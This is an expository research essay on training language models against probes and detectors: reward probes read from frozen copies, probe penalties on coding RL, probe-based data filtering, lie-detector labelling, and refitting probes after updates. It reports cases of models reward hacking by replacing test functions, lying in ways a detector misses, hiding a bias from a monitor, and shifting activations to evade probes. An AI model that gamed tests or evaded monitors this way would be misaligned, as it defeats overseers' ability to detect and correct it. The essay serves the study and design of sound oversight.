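The first term changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the activations on a given text so that the probe scores it higher, as the fine-tuning experiments in the previous section did. Standard policy-gradient training computes only the first term. If the probe reads the current model, the second term exists, but the update omits it.

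Goodfire's reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. The reward is R(x, θ₀), where θ₀ are the copy's weights. It does not depend on θ, so the second term is zero. The same text gets the same score however the student changes its activations, so the student can raise its reward only by writing something different.

The first term still favours any text that scores well. Suppose a model answers a prompt honestly 50% of the time, cheats in a way the probe flags 30% of the time and cheats in a way the probe misses 20% of the time. Flagged answers get a reward of 0 and the others get 1, so the average reward is 0.7. If each answer's probability has its own adjustable parameter (a logit), the expected update to that parameter is π(x)(R − 0.7), where π(x) is the answer's probability and R is its reward. The update is +0.15 for the honest answer, −0.21 for the flagged cheat and +0.06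 for the missed one. Training reinforces the missed cheat along with the honest answer because both get the same reward.

The outcome depends heavily on how often the missed cheat occurs at the start. If it begins at 0.1% and the flagged cheat at 49.9%, the first update favours honesty about 500 times as strongly as the missed cheat. A KL penalty also helps when evasion requires text that the earlier model would rarely write. Goodfire used such a penalty but replaced the comparison model with the current student every 192 steps, so the penalty limited only how far the student moved after the latest replacement.

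The first term can also move activations, because the weights that determine which text the model writes also produce its activations. If the reward probe reads the student, this drift can feed back into training. If the drift happens to make the probe flag bad text less strongly, that text receives a higher reward and becomes more common. Having the probe read a frozen copy instead prevents this feedback, but the copy never learns anything new, so the probe's readings may become less reliable as the student's writing moves away from the text on which the developers fitted the probes.

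### The probes after training

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes still worked on the student's own activations, and the monitoring probes did. Without inserted interventions, they detected 61% of the student's false claims, compared with 62% in the original model, and 88% of their alarms were correct.

This was the easier test to pass because the student earned rewards for its interventions, never for low probe scores on its original claims. The monitoring probes did influence the weights, since they determined which claims the student practised on, but the reward did not favour claims that the probes would miss.

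For the reward probes, the team compared best-of-32 selection using the student's activations with selection using the original model's. About 55% of interventions on correctly flagged claims succeeded either way. But a single intervention from the student already succeeded about 52% of the time, so even a useless probe might have lowered the result by only a few points. Selection helped the original model much more, raising its success rate from 17% to 31%. The smaller gain after training could mean that the student had stopped writing the failures the probes recognise, or that the probes could no longer rank what remained. The reward probes' AUC on the student's interventions would help to distinguish these two explanations.

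Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier for the student than evading the probes, but say this could change with more training. They also credit the frozen copy, but they did not include a comparison run in which the reward probes ran on the student, so we can't tell from the results how much the frozen copy contributed.

### Whether the loop closes

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* explains why a frozen copy might matter. In his brain-like design, the loop stays open because the reward adjusts desires but not the beliefs that the probe reads. He takes compassion as evidence that the brain has something like a probe. People feel good when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, so some mechanism must read their beliefs and influence the reward.

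Goodfire's frozen copy breaks the loop at the same point, and more completely, because nothing updates the copy. The second term of the gradient is zero in both cases.

In a later correction, which concerns the first term, Byrnes says that the reward can still reinforce a deception the probe misses. He adds that a plan partway towards such a deception might also earn some reward, so the system could reach the deception in small steps. Goodfire's graded scores could provide such steps more easily than a yes-or-no alarm.

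Byrnes does not claim that an open loop is enough. In his account, human social instincts have this structure, but people learn habits of attention that keep those instincts from being triggered.

### When the probe is the only reward

In one small experiment, the first term alone ruined a model. In a Stanford course report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer exactly, and a linear probe could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.98.

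They then made the probe's estimate that an answer was correct the whole reward. They ran the probe on a reference copy of the model, which the program replaced with the latest version every round. Over 100 steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. The model had learned to produce text features that had previously accompanied correct answers. It received the reward as a number, with no gradient passing through the probe, although Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the probe's role as a matter of "gradient access".

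Multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's verdict prevented the collapse. A wrong answer could then receive a reward of at most 0.1, however high the probe's score. After 100 steps, the model trained this way solved 62% of problems, compared with 61% for a model trained on the checking program's verdict alone.

Goodfire's reward had no comparable safeguard. Its judges checked whether a correction was readable and specific, but only the probe assessed whether it was true. Goodfire's model still improved, possibly for several reasons. It was 24 times larger, its KL penalty was 20 times as strong, and its correction probe was trained on about 490,000 graded examples, most of them failures. Also, a model that lacks a fact can always get some reward by retracting the claim, whereas a model that cannot solve a Countdown puzzle has no honest way to get any. No experiment has varied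 these factors one at a time.

### Penalising a model for cheating on code

A probe's score can also be subtracted from a reward that comes from another source. This is a harder test, because the behaviour that the probe penalises can then increase the other reward.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, created such a conflict with Qwen3-4B. The model earned 0.5 points for correctly formatted code and 3 more if its solution to a programming problem passed the tests. But a loophole let the model replace the function that ran the tests with one that always passed. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the intended task. Qwen hardly ever cheated before training. It started using the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it was cheating on about 79% of the test problems.

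The project compared several monitors, including a linear probe fitted to the original model's activations on honest and cheating solutions. When the probe flagged a solution, the program subtracted 3 points from the reward. No gradient passed through the probe.

All three runs with the probe penalty ended with 0% cheating, and none produced more than three cheating solutions out of roughly 51,000 written during training. Yet the probe classified only about 80% of solutions correctly during these runs. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors did worse, as the model learned to cheat in one of its three runs.

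The project's explanation for the probe's success is that it may have detected early signs of cheating. Another possibility is that its errors were mostly false alarms. Accuracy counts missed cheats and false alarms alike, but the profit from cheating depends only on the misses. If the monitor catches a share q of cheats, a cheating solution earns on average

3.5 − 3q.

At q = 0.9, cheating earns an average of 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest but wrong solution. Since most honest attempts on these problems failed, training could still favour cheating over failing. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 would lower the average for cheating to −0.1, but would also take more points from honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake.

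A minority of runs showed signs of evasion. In runs that ended in cheating, the accuracy of the probe or the language-model judge fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. The only such run with a probe used screening, which discards flagged answers instead of penalising them. In that run, the model's answers changed in ways that coincided with the probe's misses. But screening also discarded more than half of the answers at times, so the few cheats the probe missed had a large influence on each update. The project calls its evidence for evasion preliminary.

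Three runs per method are too few to establish how reliable a probe penalty is. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended the benchmark to ten runs per method and trained twice as long on the coding task. This time, most runs with a probe penalty ended in reward hacking, but they had fitted this probe, unlike the earlier one, to data from outside the coding environment. A probe fitted to cheating solutions from that environment suppressed the cheating, so the good results from 2025 may have depended on knowing the loophole in advance.

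Wong and colleagues also found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift the model's activations so that the probe scored them lower. The shift came after cheating had become common. Leaving out the second term of the gradient therefore does not guarantee that activations stay readable. To test whether the penalty selected for the shift, one would have to compare the shift with that in models that learned the same cheating without a probe.

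### A probe that only reduces noise

A probe can take part in reinforcement learning without adding any pressure on average. Policy-gradient updates are noisy because they rely on a limited sample of outputs. To reduce the noise, programs usually subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the reward to expect for the prompt, and use R − b in place of R. The part of the update that comes from b has an expected value of

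−b Σ π(x) ∇log π(x) = −b ∇Σ π(x) = −b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer, with reward 1, with probability 0.6 and a wrong one, with reward 0, with probability 0.4. For the logit of the correct answer, ∇log π is 0.4 when the model answers correctly and −0.6 when it doesn't. Without a baseline, the update is 0.4 after a correct answer and 0 after a wrong one, which averages 0.24. With a baseline of 0.5, the updates are 0.2 and 0.3, which also average 0.24 but have one-sixteenth the variance.

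Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using a correctness probe to compute this baseline. Each answer's reward would be the checking program's verdict minus the probe's average reading on the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model would gain nothing by fooling the probe, because the probe's reading of an answer would not affect that answer's reward. They wrote code for this method but did not test it, and they claim no gain in accuracy.

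The argument holds only if the baseline is independent of the output it applies to. If the program instead subtracted the probe's reading v(x) of the same answer, the update would contain an extra term, −E[v(x) ∇log π(x)], which favours answers with low readings. With a perfect correctness probe, the reading would cancel the reward and the model would learn nothing. Subtracting a deception probe's reading would penalise the model for high readings, so training would again push it to evade the probe.

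The cancellation is also exact only for the plain policy gradient. Many training programs limit the size of updates with rules that treat answers scoring above the baseline differently from those scoring below it. Under such rules, even an independent baseline can slightly change the average update.

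## A detector that labels or filters the training data

A developer can use a detector to choose or label training examples, so the detector can shape a model even if its score never enters the loss or the reward. How strongly this favours models that escape the detector depends on who wrote the examples and how often the developer repeats the scoring.

### Tracing a harmful habit to its training examples

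*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used a probe to clean training data for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, AllenAI had trained the model with DPO on 378,341 pairs of answers. A pool of 20 language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer to each prompt became the preferred one, and another, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

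During DPO the model began to comply with some harmful requests if they ended in a harmless formatting instruction, a behavior nobody had deliberately introduced. The web version of the study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor "(no more than 50 words)". The model always refused this request before DPO. Afterwards it complied 95% of the time, but still refused if the word limit was missing. Most such requests succeeded far less often. Across 120 of them, taken from real user conversations, GPT-5-mini classified 7.63% of the answers as harmful.

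To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri first looked for a direction that represented the habit. They generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 on which the model gave a harmful answer only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. For each prompt, they ran the harmful answer and the earlier harmless answer through the pre-DPO model, then subtracted the harmless answer's average layer-20 activations from the harmful answer's. They used the mean of the 150 differences, v, as the probe. Adding 2v to the pre-DPO model's activations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed it on requests without one.

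Each training pair has a vector of the same kind, u, the average activations on its preferred answer minus those on its rejected answer. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A high score means the pair teaches something like the habit, and a strongly negative score means it teaches the opposite. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer refused and the rejected answer complied.

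Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-scoring pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the same starting point. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. Without any change to the data, it was 7.63%.

| Pairs changed | Removed by probe score | Removed at random | Swapped by probe score | Swapped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13 | 6.78 | 6.38 | 7.68 |
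| 12,000 | 3.30 | 8.18 | 6.33 | 5.16 |
| 30,000 | 2.86 | 6.67 | 1.66 | 4.96 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs changed little, so the probe's ranking accounts for most of the 63% reduction. But swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, by 35%. Wrong labels probably weaken DPO and leave the model closer to how it behaved before DPO, when it refused these requests. Accuracy on a mathematics test fits this explanation, since it fell from 72.5% to about 68% whether the swapped pairs were chosen at random or by the probe, while removing pairs by probe score left it at 72.9%.

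Xiao and Aranguri also used the scores to find which of the 20 source models had contributed most to the habit. Dropping every pair that involved one of the worst four reduced harmful answers by up to 85%. That figure comes from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 differences and takes the highest cosine. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four models, and dropping any of those sets cut the rate by more than half, so the result is weak evidence against any particular source.

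### Why one pass over other models' text resembles data cleaning

Removing training data at random, instead of by the probe's ranking, produced models that behaved differently, which shows that the probe did exert selection pressure. But there was little opportunity for that pressure to favour evasion.

Let k(d) be 1 if the developer keeps the pair d and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ be the DPO loss on that pair. The model then minimises

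L(θ) = Σ k(d) ℓ(θ, d).

Other models had already written the answers, and the probe scored them using a frozen checkpoint's activations, so the gradient contains no derivative of k and the model cannot change the scores during training. It also gains nothing from writing answers that the probe would miss, because nobody scores the answers it writes.

A toxicity filter that reads text affects the model's weights in the same way as the probe, through the training data. Xiao and Aranguri used a language-model judge to rank pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was, and removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs left 3.61% harmful answers. The judge did better than the probe when they removed only 3,000 pairs, but the probe was somewhat more effective on a large scale. The judge cost about $500 to run, compared with $30 for the probe once built.

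Filtering the data once still leaves some bias, because the harmful pairs that survive are the ones the filter scored low, and the model learns from them. If there are enough of them, the model may learn a form of the behaviour that the same detector recognises poorly. A single pass adds no such examples, so they stay about as common as they were.

### Labels from a lie detector

The risk grows when the surviving examples are labelled as good. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this case with about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer written by another language model. They fitted a linear probe to 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. In their simulation, ordinary labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, in which case a more careful labeller checks the answer.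 A truthful answer is worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. An undetected lie therefore beats the truth in about 73% of comparisons.

The detector was not used further in training. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B on the labels with either DPO or GRPO. DPO is off-policy, meaning the model learns only from the existing answers. GRPO is an on-policy policy-gradient method, so the model learns from answers it writes during training. A separate reward model, fitted to the labels, scores those answers.

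The results depended mainly on three conditions:

- **The detector's true positive rate.** With GRPO, models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector had caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the data. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time.
- **The training method.** DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. One trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies lied 15% of the time. The original Llama lied in about 22% of its answers, so DPO mostly avoided making things worse.
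- **The KL penalty.** With GRPO and a detection rate of around 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At a detection rate of 90% the penalty mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

GPT-4o judged whether the answers were lies, so these rates do not depend on the detector's own readings.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns −t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t points, which exceeds the 1 point for the truth only when t is below one third. At t = 0.65 the average lie earns almost nothing, yet the GRPO models lied almost all the time, so they must have learned during GRPO to favour the lies that the detector had missed. Cundy and Gleave's detector scored other models' text only once, but the reward model, which scored every new answer, had learned from those labels to miss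 some of the same lies.

How much a labelling scheme pushes a model to escape detection depends on what the labels are used to train. Cundy and Gleave found some evidence that a better reward model makes it harder to produce an honest model. When they trained the reward model directly on the point values, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest model. They recommend a true positive rate above 90%, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and extra monitoring with detectors not used for the labelling. Their evidence comes from one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

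### Filtering the model's own outputs, once or in every round

A developer can also have a model write answers, discard those that a detector flags, and train on the rest. One round of this adds little pressure towards evasion, because the model wrote the answers before the detector had influenced it. Choosing the best of K answers makes any given answer at most K times as likely.

But a model's own text can teach another model more than its visible content. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which one model learned to cheat, a filter removed its cheating answers, and a second model trained on the rest. The second model still cheated and showed other misaligned behaviour. One possible reason is "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text that doesn't display it. According to *A quick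 list of reward hacking interventions*, this may happen particularly when both models started from the same base model. A filter that checks one answer at a time is unlikely to stop this.

Repeating the filter in every round can turn a rare, undetected cheat into most of a model's answers. Suppose a program keeps an answer if it passes some tests and the detector does not flag it, then retrains the model on what it kept. Honest attempts pass the tests a quarter of the time. One kind of cheat always passes and always escapes the detector, and it starts out as 1% of the model's answers. Each round multiplies the ratio of these cheats to honest attempts by four, so they make up about 4% of answers after one round and 91% after five. If the developer instead filtered a fixed set of texts with the same starting mixture, cheats would stay at about 4% of the filtered texts however long the model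 trained on them.

In general, if k(x) is the chance that an answer x survives a round and the model reproduces its training data exactly, its output probabilities after t rounds are

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) k(x)^t.

Reinforcement learning with reward r and a KL penalty of strength β has the optimum p_0(x) e^(r(x)/β). This equals the distribution after t rounds of filtering when r = log k and β = 1/t. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved this equivalence for models that retrain on outputs users choose from a large number of candidates. Five rounds of filtering therefore correspond to β = 0.2, and each further round weakens the penalty that holds the model near its starting point. Adding a fixed share of outside data in every round limits how far the model can move, though Ferbach and colleagues show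 that its expected reward still rises above the starting level.

The equivalence also applies when the rounds are months apart, for example when a developer trains each new release on deployment traffic that a probe has screened.

In reinforcement learning, a detector can filter answers at every training step. Discarding an answer removes it from the update, whereas a penalty can push the model away from it. Filtering therefore gives the model less information about the detector, but also less pressure to stop misbehaving. In *Steering RL Training*, the coding experiment with a loophole in the tests, filtering with a perfect detector left a cheating rate of 0.9% that was slowly rising, while penalties from the same detector kept the rate near zero. The filter discarded only solutions that failed the real tests. It kept correct solutions that also tampered with the test function, and this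 tampering grew more common during training. Across all the detectors in the project, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with filtering and one with penalties.

Wong and colleagues later found that methods that gave the model more of the monitor's signal suppressed cheating better, but that models trained with these methods evaded the monitor more often.

### Testing what a filter removed

To tell whether a filter removed a behaviour or only the examples it could detect, a developer needs a judge that played no part in the filtering. With that judge, the developer can compare how many bad answers the detector misses before and after filtering. Suppose the judge finds 100 bad answers per 1,000 from a model trained on unfiltered data, and the detector catches 80 of them. After filtering and retraining, the judge finds 30. If the detector catches 24 of those, the missed answers have fallen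 from 20 to 6, the same proportion as the caught ones. If it catches only 10, it still misses 20, so filtering has reduced only the bad answers that the detector can catch.

A developer can rule out drift by running the same check on a model retrained after removing equally many examples at random, as Xiao and Aranguri did for the harmful answers. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, was mostly separate from the probe, but it had also helped select the 150 prompts used to build the probe, so both the probe and the evaluation could have missed a behaviour that GPT-5-mini fails to recognise. To guard against this, they compared its verdicts with human labels. For OLMo, the missing step would be to compute how closely the remaining 2.86% of harmful answers match v, and to compare that with the harmful answers of a model trained after random removal.

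When the filtered text comes from a model that misbehaves, a student trained on it may also pick up the misbehavior through subliminal learning. To check, the developer can train two students on the same filtered text, one built on the same base model as that model and one built on a different base model. If only the student with the same base model misbehaves, bad examples that slipped through the filter are unlikely to be the cause, and a more accurate detector would not help much.

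## Refitting the probe on a finished new model version

In the practices described so far, a probe's readings helped determine a model's weights through the loss, the reward or the choice of data. A developer who refits a probe after training has ended adjusts the probe to the finished model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. People who accept the rule against training on probes usually allow this refitting.

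### The procedure

Suppose a developer has a harmfulness probe for version 1 of a model and then trains version 2 without using the probe. To refit the probe, the developer would:

1. freeze version 2's weights;
2. run texts labelled harmful or harmless through version 2 and save its activations at one layer;
3. find the new w and b that best predict the labels from those activations;
4. set the alarm threshold on separate harmless texts, for example so that 1% of them trigger it;
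5. measure accuracy on texts that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

A toy model with two activations shows what refitting does. In version 1, harmless texts average (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) scores these averages 0 and 2, so the threshold is set midway, at 1. In version 2, harmful texts average (1.2, 1.6), which is still a distance of 2 from the harmless average. But the old probe scores the new harmful average only 1.2, so many harmful texts will fall below the threshold. Refitting the probe to w = (0.6, 0.8) raises that score to 0.72 + 1.28 = 2 without changing the model.

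Kramár and colleagues found that probes varied considerably with their random starting values, so they fitted many and kept the ones that did best on validation data. This search selects among probes, not models. Its main danger is that the chosen probes look better on the validation data than they really are, which is why step 5 needs fresh texts.

### Why this puts no pressure on the new version

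Training and refitting are two separate calculations:

θ₂ = Train(θ₁, D)

(w₂, b₂) = Fit(θ₂, labelled texts)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two versions and D is the training data. The new probe does not appear in the first line because no gradient, reward or choice of data used to train version 2 depends on its readings. Replacing those readings with random numbers would leave θ₂ unchanged, so the probe exerts no selection pressure on version 2. The new probe is also fully held out, because version 2 had no opportunity to adapt to it.

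Fitting probes to version 2 doesn't change its weights, however many the developer fits. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by contrast, training used each refitted probe in the next weight update.

The argument also requires that version 1's probe was not used in training version 2. If the old probe screened the user conversations that went into D, it helped shape version 2. The refit still adds no pressure, but the new probe may miss the same things as the old one. A developer who rejects version 2 because of the new probe's reading also affects which models are kept, even though version 2's weights stay the same.

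### How well old probes survive further training

Whether a developer needs to refit the probe depends on the update and on the property the probe detects. Duan tested fixed probes after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for probes that detect private personal information, 36% for harmfulness probes, and 8% for probes that separate XSTest's dangerous requests from its innocent ones.

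That last figure helps reconcile Duan's results with those of Tsatsos, whose old probes lost almost no AUC on XSTest. The model updates Tsatsos tested were substantial and included distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. But Tsatsos used the same prompts as Duan's most stable probe and chose the best layer for each test, while Duan's figures cover six fixed layers. The two studies therefore agree where they overlap, and Tsatsos's results provide little evidence about a probe for private information.

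A threshold can also be badly placed even when AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a public successor. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, while AUC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows five of the comparisons, all on the same collection of prompts.

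| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to Instruct | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
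| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the last row, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, but it ranked them almost as well. On another set of prompts, the update in the first row raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. Some updates also changed the model's prompt format, so the new weights may not explain all of these changes.

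Resetting the threshold is often enough. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and used the scores to set a new threshold, which required no new labels. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting a probe's threshold cannot fix a direction that no longer fits the model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned models on a few examples and then reset a fixed probe's threshold using harmless prompts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, rose from 0.60 to 0.71. The probe was still poor, since guessing would give 0.5.

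### How much refitting recovers

Duan fitted new probes to updated models in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the old ones had lost. For example, if an old probe's AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe that recovered 98% of the loss would score 0.948. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had moved the information without erasing it, though both models were small and Duan tested only four properties.

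Refitting helped Tsatsos's probes less because they had lost less performance. Probes fitted to the successor models had AUCs 0.006 to 0.034 higher than the old probes did on the same models.

Refitting recovered much less of the lost accuracy in Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Their probes read which items in a prompt belonged together, rather than a safety property. During reinforcement learning, a fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting made up about half of the loss. The information behind the other half may have disappeared from the activations or taken a form that a linear probe could not read.

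Further training can also make a property easier for a probe to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted probes for truth to successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model. The probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model at every number of labels tested. A developer who refits may therefore get a better probe than the original.

A developer can even refit without labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations h back to the old ones. The old probe then reads Ah. Since

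w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h,

this is equivalent to giving the probe a new direction, Aᵀw. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that counted recovering half of the lost AUC, or reaching 0.70, as success. It may still leave the threshold wrong. In Shire and Kim's tests, one common way of fitting A left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

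*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference texts, rather than by activation coordinates. A probe fitted to these angles can be moved between models of different sizes, and on average it kept at least 85% of its AUC advantage over guessing. Some transfers failed even though a probe fitted to the new model could still detect the property well, so a failed transfer does not show that the information is gone.

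### When the new probe is no better than its labels

Refitting works only if the new model still encodes the property in a form the probe can express. A low AUC after refitting could mean that the model no longer encodes the property, that it encodes the property non-linearly, that the property is easier to read at another layer, or that there were too few examples, as was probably the case for Wehner and Fritz's new toxicity probes. Trying other layers and a non-linear probe helps to distinguish these explanations.

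Wrong labels are hard to notice because the probe can fit them very well. Labels can also go out of date when the model changes. Whether a request is harmful does not depend on which model reads it, so a developer can reuse labelled requests for every version. But whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model that gave it represents as true. Suppose version 1 asserted a false claim that it represented as false, and version 2 has learned to represent the same claim as true. The stored answer was a lie from version 1 but would be an honest mistake from version 2. A probe refitted with the old label would partly learn to detect false statements instead of lies.

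Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They ask, for instance, whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone or merely carrying out a trained reflex, and whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive. Some prompts may also change what the model treats as true, so that an apparent lie is sincere.

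Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to hide the bias or a learned habit of phrasing, and the two should get different labels. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the circumstances to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. Refitting the probe on version 2 would require repeating such tests, since the same behaviour could have a different cause in that version.

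#### Labels that come from the old probe

A refitted probe can repeat the old probe's misses if developers collect harmful examples only from the requests the old probe flagged in use. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the old probe catches 80 and misses 20 that use coded language. If reviewers check only the flagged requests, the new probe's harmful examples will be those 80. If the developer also labels every unflagged request harmless, the new probe will learn to give the other 20 low scores.

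The test in step 5 will not reveal the problem if its labels come from the same source. A new probe that catches all 80 known cases will appear to have 100% recall, even though its true recall is 80%.

Checking unflagged requests at random is a slow way to find the ones the probe missed. A sample of 10,000 would contain, on average, only 0.2 of the 20 missed requests. Asking testers to write difficult examples, or searching the traffic with a different kind of detector, would find such cases faster, though each method would also miss some.

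#### Staged examples

Examples written or staged for a test can also be easier to recognise than natural ones. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on constructed tests of deception but judged their probes insufficient as a robust defence.

Staging seems to matter more for some properties than for others. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compared probes trained on a model's natural behaviour, on behaviour produced under incentives or on instruction, and on text the model had not written. Probes for behaviour visible in the text worked well in new settings, but probes for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) were much less reliable.

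Stored answers from version 1 are convenient for refitting because they are already labeled, but version 2 did not write them and may produce different activations when it writes its own. A developer who refits a probe for deceptive answers therefore needs at least some answers from version 2, with new labels.

### How refitting turns into training

Refitting often reveals failures, which developers want to fix. Suppose a developer refits the probe on version 2, uses it to find bad answers, and fine-tunes the model to give better answers to those prompts. The developer then refits the probe on the fine-tuned model and repeats the process.

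| Step | What changes | Do the new probe's readings affect the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train version 2 without a probe | Model | No |
| 2. Refit the probe on version 2 | Probe | No |
| 3. Use the probe to find bad answers | Nothing | No |
| 4. Put the prompts, with better answers, in a fine-tuning set | Data | Not yet |
| 5. Fine-tune version 2 into version 3 | Model | Yes |
| 6. Refit the probe on version 3 | Probe | No further effect |

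The status changes at step 5, when the developer first updates the weights on the chosen examples. Until then, deleting the list would leave version 2 unchanged. After that update, the weights depend on the probe's readings in step 3, since random readings would have led to different examples. The refit in step 6 looks the same as the one in step 2, but the new probe reads a model that the old probe helped to shape.

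Using the probe to choose examples can pass on a lot of information, even though no gradient passes through the probe. Choosing 1,000 examples out of 100,000 can pass on about 8,000 bits, compared with three bits for choosing one of eight finished models.

Whether the selection pressure favours models that escape detection depends on which failures the developer collects. Suppose version 2 gives 100 bad answers on a test, and the probe catches 80 and misses 20. Assume that fine-tuning against either the caught or the missed answers removes 90% of that kind and, by generalisation, half of the other.

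- If the developer targets answers the probe caught, 8 of those and 10 of the missed kind remain. The model gives only 18 bad answers, but the old probe would catch just 44% of them.
- If the developer has human reviewers find the answers the probe missed and targets those, 40 of the caught kind and 2 of the missed kind remain. The model gives 42 bad answers, and the old probe would catch 95% of them.

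Both count as training on the probe's signal, but only targeting the caught answers favours behaviour that escapes the probe. If the refitted probe's labels come from independent reviewers, it may learn to recognise the 10 missed answers, and the next round of training can target them. If its labels come only from the old probe's catches, it will probably keep missing them. Another round at the same rates would then leave about 6 bad answers, 5 of them the kind the probe misses.

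The change in status is easy to overlook when different people carry out the steps. One team may save the examples a probe flagged as a test set, and another may later add that file to the training data without knowing where it came from.

### Records that would show the difference

An outside reviewer could tell refitting from training with a fairly short set of records:

- **Weights.** A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, is the same before and after a refit if the model did not change. The records should also name the checkpoint from which each version started.
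- **Data.** For every training set, the developer would list where each example came from and whether any detector's score helped to choose it.
- **Probes.** Each probe needs an entry for the model version it was fitted to, its layer and threshold, and the source of its labels.
- **Order.** Dates would show whether the developer fixed the training data before or after running the probe on the texts from which it was drawn.

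The order matters because an example can, by coincidence, be both in the training data and flagged by the probe. If a dated hash shows that the training set was complete before the first probe run, nobody can have used the new probe to select any of it.

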